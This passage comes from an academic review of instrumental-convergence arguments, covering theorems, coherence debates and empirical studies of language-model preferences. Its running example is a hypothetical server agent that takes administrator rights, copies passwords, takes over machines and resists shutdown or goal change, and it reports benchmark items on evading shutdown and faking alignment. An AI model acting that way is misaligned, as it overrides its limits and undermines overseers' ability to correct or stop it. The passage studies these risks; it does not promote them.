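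The result also depends on the assumption that shutdown gives a reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' eight-state example, an agent that shut down received the same reward forever. If we treat shutdown this way in the data center, its visit count at γ = 0.9 is 10, more than the 6.6 for a service. Suppose the ten rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent gets no reward on its way to a service. Shutdown is then best about 41% of the time if its reward repeats forever, but less than one time in 200 million if the reward comes only once. The choice matters less for more patient agents, since the 41% falls to about 14% at γ = 0.99.

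Finally, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot get from the new state to any training state. This guarantees that training did not determine the reward of any state the agent can now reach. Their proof also needs the reverse condition, which they do not list, that the agent could not reach the new states by itself during training.

To see why, suppose the server agent gets a reward of 1 per step from its old service and could have moved itself to the new data center at any time. Shutdown there gives a reward of 5, and the services there give none. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 9 from the next step on, while moving and then shutting down is worth about 4, so the agent stays. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one of those services, moving is worth about 27. An agent with the swapped goal would have moved during training, and the actual agent did not, so the swapped goal is not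 compatible with its training after all. CoinRun avoids this problem because each level is a separate game.

In this theorem, the training objective only rules out some goals. The prediction about shutdown comes from assuming that the agent has a goal and pursues it coherently in situations not covered in training. The theorem does not apply to an agent that was trained on the same objective but has no such goal. Thorstad notes that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, not acquiring power.

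### Answers from successive stages of training

If training against an objective by itself tended to produce power-seeking, we might expect more training to produce more signs of it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The first came after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the second after preference training, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, such as rewards for correct mathematics or code that passes tests.

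Each checkpoint answered the same 76 items from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The items cover six kinds of behavior, including evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behavior and strategically appearing aligned. In one item, the model manages a five-day project and must write its first daily report after a team member falls ill. The prompt includes a warning that the boss may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the answers as a check.

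| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| Preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 65.8% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 61.8% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 69.7% |
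| Final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate rose and then fell, but the evidence for the fall is stronger. More than half of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is a single high value between two much lower ones, and the judges agreed least often there. After step 200, the rate fell at every checkpoint tested. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, 13 items changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and 3 changed the other way. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, although the study did not test the checkpoints in between.

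The two judges agreed on only 68.75% of answers on average, so the exact rates are uncertain. The study also limited response length, which could account for some of the fall. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so later checkpoints may have run out of space before describing a plan.

More importantly, the study scored written answers, not actions. A model might write about evading shutdown because the prompt resembles a familiar story, or might stop writing about it without any change in what it would do. Alparslan and colleagues similarly note that a lower score on the items about appearing aligned could mean that the model does less reasoning about appearing aligned or that it expresses less of that reasoning.

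The results are still evidence against a simple link between the amount of reinforcement learning and power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. This fits the experiment with keys and chests, in which the agent learned to collect keys because they had been useful in training. A harder test would be to monitor a model as it trains on long tasks where extra access or computing power raises its score, and then see whether it takes similar opportunities to gain them on tasks where they don't help.

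## Whether behavioral coherence is required

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that an agent's choices in a new situation fit the same reward function as its choices in training. The usual reason for expecting this of capable systems is the *coherence argument*. An agent whose preferences conflict can lose things it values and get nothing in return, and a capable agent would presumably avoid that. Omohundro relied on this idea to predict that self-improving systems would become expected utility maximizers.

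### A money pump

Suppose the server agent has a budget of $1,000 and can run the web service from Dublin, Frankfurt or Madrid. It prefers Frankfurt to Dublin, Madrid to Frankfurt, and Dublin to Madrid, and it will pay $10 for any move to a city it prefers. The service starts in Dublin. The agent pays $10 to move it to Frankfurt, $10 to move it to Madrid and $10 to move it back to Dublin, for a total of $30. After 33 rounds, the agent has spent $990 and the service is still in Dublin. A hosting company that noticed the pattern could collect the money by offering the moves.

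Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No single scale of value could produce these choices, because Frankfurt would have to be worth at least $10 more than Dublin, Madrid at least $10 more than Frankfurt, and Dublin at least $10 more than Madrid. Dublin would then have to be worth at least $30 more than itself.

Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* lays out the full argument before criticizing it. A strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such systems will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, whether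 or not they calculate any utilities. Proponents usually add that maximizers tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

### What the theorems establish

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first premise. The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It states that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

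- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

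The theorem does not cover losses or exploitation, so connecting it to them requires a money pump for each condition. Money pumps depend on assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers. The one in the Dublin example works against an agent that violates transitivity. Thornley focuses on completeness because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume it.

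An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap*, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

Suppose the server agent has a gap of this kind between speed and privacy. It must choose among three arrangements:

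- A: a fast service that records what users do, with $100 left in the budget
- A−: the same service, with $90 left
- B: a slower service that records nothing, with $100 left

The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between B and either of the others. It starts with A. An operator offers to exchange A for B, and then B for A−. Neither exchange goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with its original service and $10 less.

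The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it exchanges A for B, it has turned down A, so it refuses A−. It therefore ends up with A or B. This rule doesn't require it to act against a preference, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one.

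Yet no utility function represents this agent's preferences. If A and B had the same utility, and B and A− had the same utility, then A and A− would too, but the agent prefers A to A−. So an agent can be safe from this type of exploitation without maximizing expected utility.

This refutes the inference to expected utility maximization, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect less power-seeking, because an agent can seek power without having complete preferences. Suppose administrator rights would let the agent make either service cheaper. It does better with the rights whichever service it runs, so it can prefer having them without deciding between speed and privacy.

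The premise that advanced systems will avoid dominated strategies is also doubtful, for the reason Bostrom gave: inconsistency does an agent little harm if nobody is likely to exploit it. Suppose three directors of a company rank plans X, Y and Z from best to worst. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. If they vote on two plans at a time, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, although no director has cyclic preferences. Companies with voting boards survive in competitive markets, perhaps because rivals rarely get the chance to charge a board for each switch around such a cycle. Someone who wants to cheat the server agent also has easier methods, such as a forged invoice, which would work on a perfectly coherent agent too.

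### The robot that twitches

Even if every capable system maximized expected utility, we might be unable to infer anything from this about what such systems do. Grace (2021) sets out this objection, which Rohin Shah had made earlier, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function over entire histories that gives 1 if the robot does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise.

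We can make the circling server agent coherent in the same way, by saying it values histories in which the service moves through three cities. Grace compares this to a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped the traveler for money, because the traveler wanted the trip.

The function in the twitching robot example rewards whatever the robot actually does, not twitching in general. If someone unplugs the robot and it doesn't resist, the function rewards not resisting. We have to know what the robot does before we can write the function down, so we can't use the function to predict whether the robot will protect its power supply, or anything else it will do.

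In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah accepts that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things does best by pursuing them consistently, but argues that we can't conclude from a system's intelligence alone that it cares about anything.

Grace replies that coherence could make some behavior more likely even if it rules none out. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on those an observer could invent for it. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and more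 money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

According to Grace, pressure toward coherence can come from the agent itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. The result will probably resemble the original agent with fewer internal conflicts, rather than a robot that cares only about its exact sequence of twitches. It will also be more effective, since conflicting priorities waste effort. For example, a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort reversing earlier decisions.

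Ngo commented that Grace had not solved the main problem, explaining what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent expected utility maximizer. If we infer preferences from behavior, Shah's objection still applies, and nobody has a satisfactory way to identify preferences inside the system. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when they run out. People do die if they suffer enough damage, and one could prove theorems about health points, but the concept wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a concept like this could still be very useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, provided it worked for that purpose.

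Similarly, utility may be good enough for a rough prediction about power even if it doesn't help in designing a mind. But the prediction would still depend on a description of what the system cares about, which the coherence argument doesn't supply. In the same discussion, Shah and Grace largely agreed that the argument gives a system with goals in a weak sense, such as a drive toward something at least sometimes, a reason to pursue them more consistently, but doesn't give goals to a system that has none.

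The pressure to become coherent may also be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to make itself coherent. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss, treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The server agent might meet none of them. Its developers would probably notice the bills for moving between cities and retrain it, but they would be correcting the behavior that cost them money, so other inconsistencies could remain.

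### The coherence that power-seeking needs

An agent can be incoherent about many things and still seek power. The server agent could have circular preferences among the three cities and still use the administrator's password whenever doing so would reduce downtime. The power-seeking argument requires only that the agent's preferences that bear on power be coherent.

Those preferences have to concern what happens in the world, not just which actions the agent takes. An agent that cares only about issuing permitted commands may be perfectly consistent, but it has no use for the password. Other preferences about a history can make the password useful. For example, the goal of never losing a customer's record during the year concerns the whole year, not just the server's final state, and the password might help the agent achieve it.

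The preferences also have to be stable across situations, including those where the AI could gain power. Ordinary repairs don't test this, and an average coherence score across unrelated questions wouldn't settle it, whether the score is high or low.

Finally, the agent's preferences have to extend far enough into the future for power to be worth the effort of getting it, so it matters whether the agent keeps one goal or receives a new one each session. Suppose the server agent works for ten sessions of ten hours each, plans perfectly, and nobody stops it. It starts with two machines, each of which does one unit of useful work per hour. The agent can spend an hour taking over another machine, but none of its machines do useful work during that hour.

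If the agent has one goal throughout, it tries to maximize its work over all 100 hours. After taking over x machines, it has 100 − x hours left and 2 + x machines, so it can do (100 − x)(2 + x) units of work. This is highest when x is 49, so the agent should spend 49 hours taking over machines and then use 51 machines for the remaining 51 hours, for a total of 2,601 units.

If the AI gets a new goal each session and cares only about that goal, it maximizes (10 − x)(2 + x) in the first session. It takes over four machines and does 36 units of work with the six it then has. If it keeps the machines between sessions, it takes over two more in the second session and one more in the third. It then stops at nine, because taking a tenth would not increase the work it could do in ten hours. If the company reclaims the extra machines after each session, the AI never has more than six.

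| By the end of session | One goal throughout | New goal each session, machines kept | New goal each session, machines reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 32 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 51 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 51 | 9 | 6 |

Changing the goal therefore limits accumulation but doesn't prevent it. The goals don't have to be related, since extra machines help with any of them. Session length also matters, since in a single 50-hour session the agent would take over 24 machines. But if the goal for one session were to cut the hosting bill, the agent would give machines back.

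The two agents also differ in how much they would lose if their goal changed. After 49 hours, the agent with one goal has prepared but done no useful work. If the company then gave it a new goal, its preparation would do nothing for the old one, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. The agent with a new goal each session has no stake in what its next goal will be.

Even if a company gives a language model a new task every session, training may have left the model with a lasting goal, such as getting high scores. If that goal extends to later sessions, the model has the same incentives as an agent with one goal throughout.

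### Preferences in language models

The largest claims for coherence in language models come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility scale on which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

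P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a σ of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

This scale fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The value that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

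Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system, and compared the scores with the models' utilities. The models moderately favored non-coercive power, and this preference did not change with model size. Larger models generally disliked coercive power, with some exceptions. Larger models were also more averse than smaller ones to outcomes in which their own preferences would later be reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

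These are answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes, and later researchers have questioned how much they establish. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested whether the preferences extend to slightly altered outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, repeating every question 20 times. After they removed flawed sets, 100 remained, which gave 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. A series passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

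| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before answering helped more than making it larger, and the mid-sized model did best. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If the seven win rates were all different and in random order, only one series in 5,040 would pass. But a series also passes if the model gives the same answer throughout, ignoring the improvements. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret as a measure of overall coherence, but they are evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

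A model may also have several rankings instead of one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

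Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain such results. If every item has the same type of noise, and the model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models violated this rule too often to fit this explanation, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. A mixture of rankings, with one picked at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better.

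This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their scale allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A has an average value of 2 and a σ of 10, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and a σ of 0.1. The scale predicts that the model will almost always choose B over C but will choose A over C only 58% of the time, which violates the rule. But no scale of this type can produce a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete.

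The different rankings are also not necessarily rival goals. OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations required the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe, even though those questions have correct answers. That inconsistency presumably doesn't come from competing values. Gemma 4 31B's answers required only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, so a model's coherence in one area is weak evidence of its coherence in another.

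Other tests have found the same unevenness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports high transitivity in choices between investment portfolios, but models often gave different weights to two identical portfolios when their labels or positions changed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $40 for one item and $30 for another, the person should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers, though the models were judging someone else's preferences.

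For power-seeking, the most relevant choices are those about a model's own survival and abilities. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) tested eight models on trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight, reduced computing power, restricted capabilities and leisure time. In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and topic, the model's choices varied significantly with how much was at stake. Only five combinations met the paper's standard for meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. These results are weak evidence for a stable desire to survive, but they don't rule out such a desire in particular models.

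### From choosing an outcome to working for it

A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utility scales to the models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scales correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, so the models looked coherent by this measure.

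Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model wrote two versions, one for an outcome it had ranked highly and one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes.

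The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to work hard, those entries won 76.8% of the time. The models did take some account of the sponsor, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

These results count strongly against inferring a final goal directly from a model's stated preferences, since the ranking made no measurable difference to the models' work. But the models may not have believed the offer, or training may have taught them to write equally well for almost any client. A model like that could still choose differently when an action would bring about the outcome directly rather than through a competition.

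### Whether errors become more systematic

A further source of evidence is how models fail. If a system consistently pursues an unintended goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer to a numerical question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

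They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy, so the pattern was not just due to harder questions taking longer.

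The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

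Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes further than their measurements support. Error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behavior becomes more consistent. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the variance has halved. The models they tested also date from 2025, and far more capable ones have since appeared.

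An agent can also pursue the same goal in different ways. The server agent might try to keep its access by copying the password in one run and creating a new account in another. An observer who scored its commands would find them inconsistent, even though they served the same goal.

The tasks in the study also had well-specified targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that what the developers rewarded differed little from what they intended. They warn that where the two do differ, the difference could come to account for most of the error as models become more capable. The server agent would then make fewer random mistakes and pursue the wrong target more reliably.

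Gaining power usually takes many steps, so the growth of variance over long tasks is still an obstacle. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in the study, but an agent often cannot undo an action and try again. It would have to notice and correct its mistakes as it went. Hägele and colleagues expect error correction to make models less incoherent, and developers have good reason to train for it, because a server agent that loses track of a long repair is of little use.

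## How much follows for a coherent agent with unknown goals

Even if we assume that the server agent is a perfect expected utility maximizer, we still don't know its final goals. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can't infer the agent's goals from its skill. Two philosophers have used models of agents with random goals to ask whether we could still predict that the agent will seek power.

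### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), represents an agent's desires as a function that gives each *world*, or complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies the agent. Gallow draws this function at random under three main conditions. Every world has the same expected value. Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. And learning the values of some worlds gives no information about the others. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gallow says there is a *bias* toward one of n options if the agent's chance of choosing it is better than 1 in n. This is a low bar, since with a hundred options, a 2% chance of choosing one would count as a bias toward it.

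An agent can have desires about its own choices as well as their results, so one that wants to calculate pi might dislike interrupting its work to take over the planet. Gallow proves that, given any two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. Biases can therefore appear only when the agent has at least three options or when a choice leads to further choices.

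One bias is toward options that leave less to chance. Suppose the server agent can make three repairs. Two have certain results, and the third is equally likely to have either of two other results. The value of this gamble is the average of the values of its two possible results, so it is very high or very low less often than the value of a certain repair. If the values of all four results follow the same normal distribution, the agent chooses each certain repair about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because an agent cannot easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter.

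Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. It can reach three worlds: a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with the new ones. If the values of these worlds are independent and follow the same distribution, each world has a one-in-three chance of being best, so the agent has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires. Gallow expects a similar bias in many other decisions, but not all.

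Finally, agents tend to make choices that allow more choices later. If an agent can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, it takes the first only when that prize is the best of the five, so it waits 80% of the time.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias toward leaving more choices open is not a bias toward survival. The agent can either end the game and stay alive for certain, or play a round with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose we limit the game to three rounds, so that the agent can plan to play zero, one, two or three. If it is equally likely to adopt each plan, it plays the first round 75% of the time, and its overall chance of dying is about 22%. Playing can lead to more choices, but the agent may die before it gets to make them.

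Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. An agent might have fewer choices to make in a world without people, since other agents force decisions on it. And a choice that a bias favors can still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion prefer round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick 500,000,000.

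### Whether similar outcomes have similar values

Several readers of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected to the condition that worlds have unrelated values. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably also like a world with a million and one. Thorstad's Dreamland case raised the same problem for Turner and colleagues.

The roulette result depends on this condition. Suppose the agent cares only whether it ends up alive or dead, not how many rounds it plays. If it prefers life, it stops at once, and if it prefers death, it keeps playing. Random desires make these preferences equally likely, so it starts playing 50% of the time instead of 75%. This removes the bias toward playing but doesn't create a bias toward survival, which would require survival to lead to other outcomes the agent might want.

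One reader proposed a case in which an agent can first improve its technology, so that its later actions have larger effects. For example, suppose an agent has two steps to move a dial that starts at 0. It can move the dial by 1 at each step and finish at −2, 0 or 2. Or it can spend the first step on an upgrade, then move the dial by 10 and finish at −10 or 10. If each final position has an unrelated random value, the upgrade is best only 40% of the time. But if the agent wants the dial as high as possible, or wants it as low as possible, the upgrade is best every time.

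Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases in such cases. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, but those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both biases from the example by assuming that the agent knows the results of its actions and has the same number of actions with or without the technology.

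Gallow didn't directly answer the point about similar outcomes in this exchange, but defended the distribution to another reader as the most natural one and asked what critics would use instead. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims that power-seeking follows even if we know nothing about an agent's goals. But it doesn't make the distribution realistic, and the dial example shows how much the answer can depend on which distribution we use. One commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training produces. If so, we can't settle the question without evidence about learned goals.

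### Power as a wider range of prospects

Tarsney reaches a conclusion more favorable to instrumental convergence, without assuming that values are unrelated. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a *decision tree*, which branches at choices and chance events, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

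Tarsney calls a utility function random if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function.
- No region of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

Suppose we have a way to rank positions in decision trees, and an agent must choose between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked position. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

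Tarsney then defines four ways for one position to give more power than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other position offers, and every small change to each of them | Absolute |
| More lotteries in the first sense, after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
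| More lotteries in the second sense, after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose the server agent can make the service fast, cheap or private. With restricted rights, it can guarantee only a fast service or a cheap one, but with administrator rights it can guarantee any of the three. If no two outcomes have equal utility, a private service is the agent's favorite one time in three, and then it takes the rights. Otherwise it is indifferent, because it can get its favorite either way. If it settles ties by flipping a coin, it takes the rights two thirds of the time. Under Gallow's conditions, a fast service with administrator rights would count as a different world from a fast service without them, and likewise for a cheap service. There would then be five worlds instead of three, and if their values followed the same distribution, the agent would take the rights 60% of the time.

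Suppose taking the rights carries some risk that an operator will notice and leave the agent with its least favorite outcome. Any such risk will stop an agent that was indifferent from taking them. An agent whose favorite is a private service will take them only if its second choice is enough worse than its favorite. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, a 10% risk reduces the share of agents that take the rights to 30%, and a 50% risk reduces it to about 17%.

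The result is different if restricted rights make every repair unreliable. Suppose an agent with restricted rights gets the outcome it aims for only 80% of the time, and each of the other two 10% of the time. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes then has better prospects with administrator rights, and takes them if there is no risk. All of these agents would accept any risk below 10%, but none would accept a risk above 20%.

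Tarsney uses these definitions to support some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Free information also never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it. General-purpose resources may increase an agent's power whatever it wants, although Tarsney notes that this is a considerable idealization. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position will rarely offer everything that another does.

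### When power does not settle the choice

A measure of power that ranks every pair of positions would not solve this problem. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be convergent in even the weak sense if convergence has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

In a version of the proof with four outcomes, the agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

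An agent that is easy to please gives one of four outcomes a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 by raising the probability of a good one. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by raising the probability of the good one. Whichever position a ranking puts first, there is some distribution of utility functions under which most agents choose the other. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the kinds of goals agents tend to have.

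An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than this, however easy or hard its goals are to satisfy. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still turn it down if its prospects were already very good or if trying to get it meant giving up too much. If future AI systems are among many competing agents, none of which can get close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

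An agent might also object to power-seeking itself, and then we could no longer be certain that it would take any particular action. But Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to be averse to seeking power than to be attracted to it. This is reasonable for a random agent, but not for a server agent whose developers trained it to leave passwords alone.

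### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), argues that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it is to *promote* a goal. On an obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing cannot always be the baseline. Suppose a job applicant will be hired only if they do nothing further. Doing nothing then promotes their goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to always compare an action with a particular alternative.

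This makes Bostrom's conclusion less alarming. For almost any goal, an agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only if it must choose between the two. Sharadin compares this to a man named Brett, who has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison. That gives us no reason to fear Brett unless we expect him to face that choice.

It would be more worrying if an agent had reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals don't provide such a reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Sharadin reaches a similar conclusion using another account, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to one where the goal is achieved. Giving a millionaire an extra dollar doesn't bring the world closer to one where they have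 bought the gum.

Bostrom's examples tend to involve open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most possible goals are like this. Even if having more resources would always help, trying to get them might not, because the attempt could be difficult or fail disastrously.

Proponents could avoid the question of promotion by stating their thesis in terms of expected utility, since a maximizer already compares each action with all its alternatives. But Sharadin's examples would still matter. Bostrom's paperclip maker kept acquiring resources to recheck its 32 paperclips because it had unlimited time and nothing better to do. If it had only five minutes, or if extra resources were hard to get, it might reasonably stop. So whether even a perfect maximizer with an easily achieved goal seeks extreme resources depends on its deadline and its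 alternatives.

### The timing problem

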